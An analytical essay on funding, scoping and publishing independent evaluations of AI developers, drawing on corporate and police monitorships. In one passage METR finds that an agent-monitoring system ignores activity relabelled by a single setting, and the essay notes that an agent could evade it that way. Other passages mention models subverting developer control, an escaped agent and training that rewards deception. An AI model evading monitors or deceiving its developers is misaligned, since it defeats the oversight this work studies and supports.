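The trust's money eventually runs out, and Meta decides whether to give more. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Oversight Board calls this a vulnerability because Meta is still the trust's only contributor. She says the arrangement has not compromised the board's independence, though a member would be unlikely to say otherwise. She recommends an industry-wide fund so that oversight doesn't depend on any single company.

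A big enough trust wouldn't need further contributions. If trustees spend 4% of its value each year, a trust of $250 million can pay for $10 million of work a year more or less indefinitely. At the same rate, the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture over five years would produce $40 million a year if it were put in a trust. That is less than the $200 million a year Anthropic now plans to spend, but the funding would continue after the five years ended and after a change of management.

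Permanent funding gives an evaluator less reason to do good work, so the trustees should be able to move the money to another evaluator. The developer shouldn't appoint the trustees, because it could then use them to take away funding it had promised not to take away itself.

#### A pooled industry fund

Stanciuc reported that Anthropic itself would prefer pooled or government funding. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) make the most detailed proposal for a pool in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditor. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors,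 and move them to a different company after a set period.

Setting contributions by formula is a good idea because it stops a company from cutting its contribution after a bad report, but capital spending is a poor base for the formula. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, and rent generally doesn't count as capital spending, so they might pay little while the cloud companies that own the data centres paid a lot. A charge on all spending on computing would be harder to avoid. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A 0.05% charge on that amount would raise up to about $260 million over the life of the agreements.

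Developers have already pooled money in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which holds more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. An outside organisation, Meridian Prime, administers the fund. But it pays for AI safety research, which threatens its backers less than an inspection of their own offices would. It is also about a hundredth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest with Accenture.

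Pooling companies' contributions only partly weakens each one's influence. If five developers contributed equally, each would supply 20% of the fund, a larger share than Washington Mutual had of the Office of Thrift Supervision's fee income. A member could put pressure on the whole fund by threatening to leave. Members should therefore be required to commit for several years at a time, pay their contributions in advance, and give long notice before leaving.

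The members might also agree to keep scrutiny mild, as the accountants did when they refused to pay for the reviews in 2000. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a more encouraging example. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread. It published what it found and could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. The banks had good reason to be strict with one another, because a panic at one could bring down the rest.

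AI developers have some of the same motive, since a disaster at one company could bring harsh regulation on all of them. It is hard to say whether this motive would outweigh their shared interest in being left alone. Either way, most members of the fund's governing body should come from outside the industry, and no developer should be allowed to vote on its own assessment.

A levy set by law would prevent developers from threatening to leave the pool, and it would also cover developers that never volunteered for one. It could use the same formula and independent administrator, with a regulator collecting the money as the OCC does from banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract among willing developers and turn it into law later, which seems sensible because the contract could begin much sooner.

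#### Philanthropy

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's money, and METR shows that donations can support a serious organisation. It lists many donors, including large foundations such as Pew and Packard and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, so it could probably survive losing any one of them. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that philanthropy can support the whole field, because donations are unpredictable and there aren't enough of them.

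Donors also influence which questions evaluators ask. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations developed with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given large sums to prevent AI catastrophes. The organisations also share people. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce.

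Unlike these donors, Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI will soon destroy humanity "crank claims", but his point about funding doesn't depend on who is right. Donors who fear a catastrophe are unlikely to reward evaluators for going easy on developers. They may instead reward evaluators for finding signs of danger, or steer them towards loss of control and away from more ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice. If all evaluators rely on the same few donors, they may all miss what those donors overlook.

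#### Public money

Governments can fund evaluators without charging developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models itself and also helps fund METR. It is reasonable to argue that taxpayers should meet some of the cost because the public benefits from good evaluations, but also reasonable to object that developers create the risks and can easily afford the checks.

Governments have their own reasons to want a favourable report. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A ministry that had just bought a developer's models for its own staff might not welcome a finding that the models were unsafe. Lawmakers can also cut an annual budget much faster than they can repeal a levy.

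Public salaries would also make it hard to recruit evaluators, since even METR struggles to match what AI companies pay. A government could avoid this problem by giving multi-year grants to outside evaluators, which can set their own pay. If several governments contributed, no single government could silence an evaluator by withdrawing its grant. METR already receives money from British and European public bodies as well as private donors, but the companies it evaluates still give it free tokens.

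## Who decides what the monitor may examine?

Even a well-funded monitor that the company didn't choose will miss a problem it isn't allowed to look for. When US prosecutors impose a monitor, they make the final decision on what it examines, but in OpenAI's pilot, the company decides whether evaluators may see more than it first offered.

### From mandate to work plan

The settlement agreement sets the initial scope of a company monitorship. In a foreign bribery case, for example, the monitor usually has to judge whether the company's accounting controls and compliance programme can prevent and detect further bribes. Under the Justice Department's rules of March 2008, a monitor's duties should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of the same misconduct happening again. The monitor's job is not to reinvestigate the original crime or search for unrelated ones.

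The monitor then writes a work plan, which lists the offices to visit, the people to interview and the transactions to test. The company and the prosecutors comment on it. If the company and the monitor still disagree, the prosecutors decide.

A company can withhold some material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. But standard agreements require it to tell the monitor and the prosecutors in writing what kind of material it is withholding and on what legal grounds. The prosecutors can then press for access.

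The company's lawyers can narrow the scope of the monitor's work twice, first when they negotiate the mandate and again when they comment on the work plan. The negotiation matters more, because the work plan can't include anything outside the mandate.

### How a clean report can mislead

Auditors had checked working conditions at two garment factories in Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh, before it collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. The organisation behind the audit standard pointed out that it covered labour conditions, not the structure of the building. A factory in an unsafe building could therefore pass an honest audit.

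METR found a similar gap in March 2026, when it tested the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that one system covered only activity that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, and the system then ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

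Suppose a monitoring system covers only 70% of what agents do and flags 98% of the harmful actions within that 70%. If harmful actions are spread evenly, it flags about 69% of them overall (0.98 × 0.70). An agent that knows how to change its label could avoid the system altogether. An evaluator with a mandate only to measure the system's accuracy would truthfully report 98%. To discover the uncovered 30%, the evaluator would have to be able to trace activity from agent to alarm.

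A narrow report does little harm if readers know what it left out. But a company can quote the conclusion without saying what the monitor examined, as a factory owner could have done with a labour audit that found no violations.

### Apple and Michael Bromwich

The best-known fight over a monitor's scope began in 2013, after Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise e-book prices. She ordered Apple to improve its antitrust training and compliance, and to pay for an outside monitor for two years. In October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department. He was to assess whether Apple's antitrust policies and training, as they stood 90 days after his appointment, were reasonably designed to prevent and detect violations. He could interview Apple's staff and inspect its documents.

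Bromwich started immediately and asked to meet Apple's chief executive Tim Cook, other senior executives and board members. Apple replied that he should wait until the 90 days had passed, because the policies he was supposed to judge didn't exist yet. By late December he had spent 13 hours interviewing 11 people, seven of whom were lawyers. Cote ruled in January 2014 that Apple had the 90 days to rewrite its policies, but that Bromwich could get to know the company in the meantime.

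Apple also complained that Bromwich was conducting a roving investigation. He wanted to interview people such as the designer Jonathan Ive and the board member Al Gore, who had little to do with the price of e-books. In February 2014, an appeals court let the monitorship continue but recorded the government's concession that Bromwich was there to assess the compliance programme and how Apple taught it to staff, not to investigate whether people were breaking antitrust law. He could demand documents and interviews only on subjects relevant to that job.

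The third dispute was about fees. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and he hired an antitrust lawyer at $1,025 an hour to supply expertise he lacked. His first invoice, for about two weeks of work, came to more than $138,000. Cote's order had given Apple ten days to object in writing to anything the monitor did, and the courts held that Apple should have used that procedure before asking them to remove him.

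Finally, Apple accused Bromwich of bias. In December 2013 he had given a sworn statement about Apple's lack of cooperation, and the government used it to argue against the company. In May 2015 the appeals court criticised him for helping one side in a lawsuit, which it thought was the opposite of good practice for a court-appointed monitor. But it did not think this was enough to disqualify him.

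Apple was right that the original order left room for overreach. A monitor who could inspect documents with no agreed limit on their subject could stray far from antitrust training, and at $1,100 an hour he would have a financial reason to. Apple's objection to an early start was much weaker. It is hard to see how anyone could assess a company's training without first learning how the company works, and senior executives had been at the centre of the conspiracy. When the government agreed to end the monitorship in October 2015, it said that Apple had never really cooperated, though its compliance programme had improved a lot.

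The February ruling set a definite limit that neither side could have set alone. It probably helped both, since Apple could point to the limit and Bromwich could insist on anything within it.

### How police monitors define compliance

A police consent decree can have hundreds of numbered paragraphs, many of them too general to check directly. One might, for example, require supervisors to investigate every use of force thoroughly. The monitor has to define "thoroughly" precisely enough that two people reading the same file would reach the same judgment.

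Monitors usually assess compliance in steps. Under Chicago's decree, which took effect in 2019, the police department generally reaches preliminary compliance with a paragraph when it has a suitable policy, secondary compliance when it has trained its officers, and full compliance when officers follow the policy in practice. To assess full compliance, a monitor often checks each case in a sample against a list. In Albuquerque, the monitor generally expected about 95% of cases to comply.

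A department that falls short of the required standard is more likely to pass if the monitor checks only a small sample. For example, a department that does the job properly 90% of the time and needs a score of 95% to pass has a 39% chance of passing by luck if the monitor checks 20 files, but only about a 6% chance if the monitor checks 100.

The choice of records also matters, because a monitor who samples only use-of-force reports will miss cases where an officer hit someone and never filed a report. To find those cases, the monitor has to compare the reports with other records, such as body camera footage, complaints and injuries noted at the jail. If a city can persuade a monitor to check only the reports, it can look better without changing how its officers use force.

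The monitor normally shows its methods to the city and the Justice Department before using them. Either can object, and the judge settles disputes that they can't resolve with the monitor. Other people have much less say. In 2002 an appeals court allowed the Los Angeles police union to join the case over that city's decree but kept out a group of residents and community organisations. In Chicago, however, a coalition of community groups negotiated the right to go to the judge if the city breaks the decree.

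### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI agreed on separate terms with each of its assessors. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of what Apollo Research and METR would initially receive, and Transluce published its own terms.

| Assessor | Models | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Selected released and unreleased models, with copies saved during training | Relevant training data, test results, changes made to training and behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged |
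| METR | Copies saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts of training and tests from that run, and records of misbehaviour flagged during it |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments |

This is far more than an outsider gets by sending questions to a finished model. Transluce, for example, can read models' raw chains of thought and use some of its own tests. But OpenAI selected the models and most of the records. If Transluce needs a test it wasn't given to explain a strange result, it has to ask OpenAI, which decides whether to provide it.

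OpenAI also controls which of its staff the assessors can question. NPR reports Apollo can talk to employees on a pre-approved list. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

That may be enough to get a technical question answered, but it is a poor way to hear from a worried engineer, because OpenAI would know about the conversation before it had properly begun. The researchers dismissed in the autumn said their dismissals had already made some staff afraid to speak.

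No assessor can read the messages OpenAI's staff send one another on Slack, their internal chat service. These messages record what people knew at the time, before they had a reason to revise their account. An evaluator who wanted to know why OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand the Hugging Face incident would probably start with them.

### Does the access fit the questions?

In September, Apollo made the case for embedded evaluators, arguing that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Apollo proposed in its principles, published the next day, that the developer state what it believes about the safety of its models and the evaluator try to verify or disprove each claim. It presented this as a minimum for assessing whether models scheme against their developers.

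OpenAI had already proposed something similar. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, explains that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with stated assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing an activity's risks well enough. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether its staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether its training rewards deception. It also wanted them to test its safeguards under realistic conditions and to "identify risks we may have missed".

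Starting an evaluation from the developer's claims keeps it from becoming the roving investigation that Apple feared. But it also gives the developer a good deal of influence over the scope, because the company writes the claims. For example, an evaluator could confirm the claim "Our monitoring system flags 98% of harmful actions it sees" without learning how much the system doesn't see. Evaluators should therefore also be able to propose their own claims.

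Some claims also need much more access than others. Apollo is testing four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's control during internal use. A single transcript of an attempt would disprove this claim, but confirming it is far harder, even with a random sample of transcripts.

If attempts occur in a fraction p of all transcripts, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if Apollo found no attempts in a random sample of 30,000 transcripts, it could be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than about 1 in 10,000, provided it would recognise an attempt. If OpenAI's agents had produced 100 million transcripts, there could still be 10,000 attempts among them. If OpenAI chose the transcripts, the calculation wouldn't apply, because nobody could tell how the chosen ones differed from the rest.

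The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's question about whether staff followed a safety case. Documents can show what staff were supposed to do, but to learn what they did, an evaluator needs to talk to them freely or read what they wrote at the time. The pilot restricts conversations with staff and rules out access to what they wrote. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid, one-on-one conversations with relevant staff and the same access as a senior employee who does similar risk assessments. By that standard, the pilot gives evaluators too little access to check some of what OpenAI says it wants checked.

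### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators could at least tell readers how much confidence their access supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage heads AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
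|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly conclusions about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company supplies | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions across the company's systems and decisions that take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
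| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The scale is useful because two reports can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. "We found no sign of sabotage" is weak evidence if the company picked the transcripts, but stronger if the auditor drew them at random and checked that the archive was complete.

OpenAI's pilot probably falls between the first two levels. The assessors see a lot of non-public information, but each examines only a small part of the company, and OpenAI chooses that part. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, since METR's team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

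A level describes how an audit was set up and can't guarantee that the auditor was competent. A careless team with full access might miss what a skilled team would find in a few transcripts. A developer might also seek a high level for a harmless part of its business and advertise it. Brundage and colleagues would limit this risk by having auditors consider the whole organisation and adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which could happen within days of a change to a model.

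### Why developers limit access

Developers have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone working on site will learn things by accident, such as by overhearing a remark about how engineers solved a difficult training problem. A competitor might value that remark more than a document. Details of the controls a company uses to contain its AI agents could also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has yet tested those controls.

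Other fields protect comparable secrets without keeping examiners out. In American patent cases, one company's experts can read a rival's source code on a secured computer that records each inspection, but they can't take copies away. European bank inspectors work in lockable offices and can read the bank's systems but not change them. An AI developer could likewise give evaluators company laptops, log what they open and check their notes before they leave.

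Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator bound by a waiting period could pose less risk than an employee who can leave for a competitor. Security is therefore a good reason to control how evaluators examine something, but rarely a good reason to deny them access.

The legal worries are harder to answer. A court can demand an evaluator's records, and lawyers suing an AI developer would want them. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Showing outsiders a lawyer's advice can also forfeit its confidentiality. As long as evaluations are voluntary, a developer that gives evaluators access takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

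Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise to warn the developer of any legal demand and ask courts to seal sensitive records, though they accept that some risk will remain. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices, without letting developers escape responsibility for harm. If the law required every leading developer to admit evaluators, those that volunteer would no longer be at a disadvantage.

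Internal messages raise all these problems, since one channel may contain trade secrets, customers' data, legal advice and personal medical information. The open letter accepts an exception for data belonging to customers and other third parties. OpenAI could start with the channels used by the teams that train models and respond to alarms, and leave out those used by lawyers and human resources. Evaluators could run the searches, and an outside lawyer could remove privileged messages from the results. This would be slower than giving evaluators direct access to the messages, but much better than giving them no access.

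### Publishing every request for access

Transluce has promised that its published record of access requests will also explain how OpenAI's decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Keeping such a log takes little work and doesn't require OpenAI to reveal the material itself. American courts use a similar record, called a privilege log. A party that withholds documents as confidential legal communications has to describe them well enough for its opponent to challenge the decision to withhold them.

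A public log of the monitor's requests and the developer's responses makes it harder to refuse a request quietly. If a developer turns down an awkward request that isn't logged, readers may never know that anyone asked. Once the refusal is on record, journalists and lawmakers can ask about it, and the next evaluator can request the same thing. Logs from several developers would also show which requests developers normally grant. If Anthropic routinely supplied a kind of record that OpenAI always refused, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that no company could safely share it.

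But a simple count of requests could be very misleading. Here is an invented log from an evaluation of a monitoring system:

| Request | Outcome | Days taken | Reason | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three saved copies of a model | Granted | 2 | None needed | None |
| List of all monitoring systems | Granted | 4 | None needed | None |
| Random sample of agent transcripts | Company chose the sample | 21 | Customer data | Could not estimate how often agents misbehave |
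| Messages between engineers about one alarm | Declined | 30 | Legal advice | Could not establish when staff knew |

The last column shows that the evaluator couldn't answer either of the two most important questions, even though the developer could say that it had granted three of four requests at least in part. A delay can also have the same effect as a refusal. In a six-week pilot like Transluce's, an approval that takes 30 days leaves the evaluator less than two weeks to use what it receives.

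The log would also miss requests that nobody made. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may not want to appear demanding, and a friendly word from the developer ("legal will never agree to that") could keep a request from being written down. The evaluator also may not know that a useful record exists, so the developer should start by giving it a list of training runs, monitoring systems and types of records. The developer should also let the evaluator publish what it asked for and didn't get during negotiations over the terms, when the developer makes its largest decisions about access.

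Some log entries would be sensitive. For example, a request for "the logs of the agent that escaped on 3 May" would reveal that an agent had escaped. The public version could describe such a request in general terms, as long as the full version went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, to which Transluce can already take disagreements about access. Evaluators could also abuse the log by requesting things they don't need, just to collect refusals. Requiring them to say which claim each request would help test should discourage this.

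A refusal alone is not evidence that a developer is hiding something, since some requests would expose a customer's data or a company's legal advice. Readers can't judge the reason for a refusal without seeing the material, so someone who can see it has to judge for them, as prosecutors do when a company under a settlement agreement withholds documents from its monitor. With that review added, a log of refusals would be worth including in every evaluator's contract. Transluce's report will give the first indication of how much such a log can reveal.

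## Who gets to read what the monitor finds?

A log of refused requests shows readers what a monitor couldn't examine, but they also need to know what the monitor found. Monitors of companies mostly report their findings in confidence, while monitors of police departments usually file theirs publicly with a court.

The Justice Department's standard settlement agreements keep company monitors' reports private, on the grounds that the reports will probably contain confidential business information and that publishing them could discourage people from cooperating. The department can still release a report if it decides that its duties require disclosure. A police monitor usually shows a draft report to the city and the Justice Department, who can point out errors, but the monitor decides what to change before filing it.

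Evaluators of AI developers publish reports, as police monitors do, but the developer reads each report first and can have parts of it removed.

### Secrecy and candour

Root argues for confidentiality. A traditional court monitor owes the parties little more than a truthful account of whether they are obeying the order, but Root thinks a company monitor's recommendations are closer to a lawyer's advice to a client. She argues that this advice would work better under binding rules about who may learn what. In 2014, monitors had only loose standards that varied from case to case. She proposed a law to protect communications among the monitor, the company and the government, much as the law protects what clients tell their lawyers.

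Companies also fear private lawsuits. A monitor's report may describe in detail how the company's controls failed, which is what a customer or shareholder suing the company would need to prove. A company that expects the report to be used this way will tell the monitor less.

Root acknowledges that under her proposal, a monitor with a protected relationship might shield the company's misconduct, the public would learn less, and people with good claims against the company could lose evidence. In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), published under the name Veronica Root Martinez, she later argued for telling the public more about how monitorships turn out.

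These positions are compatible, because candour matters most in interviews. An employee who admits to ignoring a warning has good reason to want the interview notes kept private, but much less reason to object if the monitor publishes a general conclusion that staff ignored warnings. A monitor can usually publish its conclusions and methods while protecting its sources.

Publication also lets outsiders check the monitor. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC released a heavily redacted copy of PwC's clean report on Facebook, and critics could compare its conclusion with what had happened to users' data. In the earlier model, publication raises q, the chance that someone discovers a monitor's leniency. Only the company and officials read a confidential report. The company won't complain about leniency, and the officials may not have time to check for it.

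### The HSBC monitor's report

In December 2012 the bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over weak controls that had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors deferred the charges for five years and required a monitor. Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, became the monitor.

Judge John Gleeson approved the agreement in 2013 but said he would supervise how the two sides carried it out. In early 2015 Cherkasky completed a report of about 1,000 pages. Prosecutors told Gleeson in a short summary that the monitor thought the bank was improving too slowly. Gleeson ordered them to file the full report, and they filed it under seal, which kept it from the public.

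That November Hubert Dean Moore Jr., an HSBC customer in Pennsylvania, wrote to Judge Gleeson asking for the report. He had complained to a federal agency about the bank's handling of his mortgage and hoped the report would support his case. Gleeson treated the letter as a formal request to unseal the report. In January 2016 he ruled that the public had a constitutional right to read it and ordered the release of a version without the most sensitive passages.

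HSBC and the Justice Department appealed. They argued that bank employees and foreign regulators would be less willing to help the monitor if the report became public, and that criminals could use it as a guide to the bank's weaknesses.

The appeals court reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017 because the report wasn't a "judicial document", a reason that had little to do with those harms. The public's right of access covers judicial documents, which are those relevant to a judge's work. The court held that prosecutors, not judges, supervise a deferred prosecution agreement, unless someone shows that the prosecutors have behaved improperly. Since Gleeson had no power to supervise the agreement, the report wasn't relevant to his work, even though he had ordered it filed. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed with the result but suggested that Congress consider giving courts a larger role.

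BuzzFeed News and its reporter Jason Leopold also sought the report, under the Freedom of Information Act. A trial judge let the Justice Department withhold all of it under an exemption for bank examinations. In 2024 another appeals court sent that case back because the department first had to show what harm it expected from releasing the report.

The HSBC case explains much of the difference between police monitors and company monitors. A police monitor helps a judge enforce a court order, so the monitor's reports are part of the judge's work. A company monitor usually helps prosecutors decide whether a company has complied with a settlement. Evaluators of AI developers work under neither a court order nor a settlement, so what the public learns from them depends on their contracts with the developers.

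### What the AI contracts allow

A redaction right lets the monitored body have material removed from a report before others read it. Anthropic argues that it needs this right because some information about its safety work could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Instead, it offers to show evaluators far more than the public sees and have them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

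The terms differ considerably from one evaluator to another.

| Evaluation | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of gpt-oss for OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI had to approve the whole post | METR disclosed the approval and one important edit |
| METR at Anthropic (2026) | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
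| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it | How redactions or refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask for redactions. Transluce can appeal disputed redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

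The ban on publishing results from internal-only models could matter more than the redactions. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests reliably detected deception in a model already on sale but missed it in a more capable internal one. Transluce could publish only the first result. It could add that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know whether it had left out a serious failure or just a useful example. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting Transluce publish the internal model's results once that model goes on sale, or after a fixed delay if it never does.

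Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This limit is useful but would be hard to enforce, since the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential too. If OpenAI had to give a specific reason for every redaction, the Safety and Security Committee could at least judge whether the reason was genuine.

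The right to say that a restriction mattered is valuable even if an evaluator never needs it. Readers can take an evaluator's silence as a sign that nothing important is missing, but only if they know that it always discloses important redactions. Apollo Research calls its powers to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to its pilot. Evaluators would do better still to promise to use these rights whenever a restriction matters.

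### The gpt-oss review

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. Because a developer can't recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, OpenAI trained it further as a malicious user might, to see whether it could become highly capable at helping with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. METR reviewed the experiment's methods.

OpenAI kept the review narrow. It considered only recommendations that would improve its tests for catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked from an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier model. It then questioned the researchers.

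METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as adopted and classed one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. In that recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were.

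The review took place under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and explained in a footnote that OpenAI had asked for one material edit. When discussing the missing criteria, METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI considered its drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison but kept its conclusions.

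OpenAI approved a post that criticised it for not publishing its criteria, so approval did not mean uncritical praise. But the one passage that METR removed concerned the same criticism. METR considered a difference between the draft and the final paper worth mentioning, but readers cannot find out what it was.

Readers can't infer how OpenAI would have treated a much harsher post. This is the main problem with a right of approval, and it grows with the number of reviews. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews, 30 of which find a serious problem, and developers block 20 of those 30. Readers then see 80 reports, ten of them critical. Even if every published report is accurate, readers will conclude that 12.5% of reviews find a serious problem, when the true figure is 30%.

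METR's report on GPT-5, in the same year, went through a similar process. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the public version omitted: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Such a list puts almost no burden on the developer and is much more informative than a statement that the developer reviewed the report.

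### METR's report on Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held roughly 15 interviews and examined internal figures on computing power, staffing, benchmark scores and AI use.

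METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the missing evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

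Readers can still check some of the argument. One published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. METR calculated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

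| Conclusion | What readers have to go on |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | A published estimate, with ranges and alternative analyses |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast | The published estimate plus METR's judgement of evidence that readers mostly can't see |
| AI causes about 80% of the speed-up | A guess that METR calls substantially uncertain |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop the acceleration | METR's word, since Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks |

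Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, most regrets losing the last of these. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also thinks METR hinted that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be overreading METR, which wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together.

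The redactions don't show that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing. Details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to competitors, and Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that alarmed many people. However, that conclusion may also please investors, who would hear that the company's products are improving twice as fast. So the report is only modest evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that was bad for its business as well as its reputation.

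#### Comparing the private and public versions

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

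The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers would probably have pictured a number well below two, and those who had only the public version couldn't have known it was so close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. An evaluator that can't publish all its evidence can still help readers by telling them when a company's public wording gives the wrong impression.

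Evaluators can check redactions in the same way. In an earlier review, METR (2025) read Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models with and without the redactions, and judged them justified on balance. A second evaluator could do this for METR's November report. It would need to promise the same secrecy as METR, so Anthropic would lose little. Readers would then no longer have to rely on a single organisation's account of what is missing.

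#### Why AI reports need more evidence

Investors rarely ask to see the invoices behind an audit, because accountants have agreed rules for turning invoices into accounts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of AI systems escaping human control has no comparable rules. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine its developers, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

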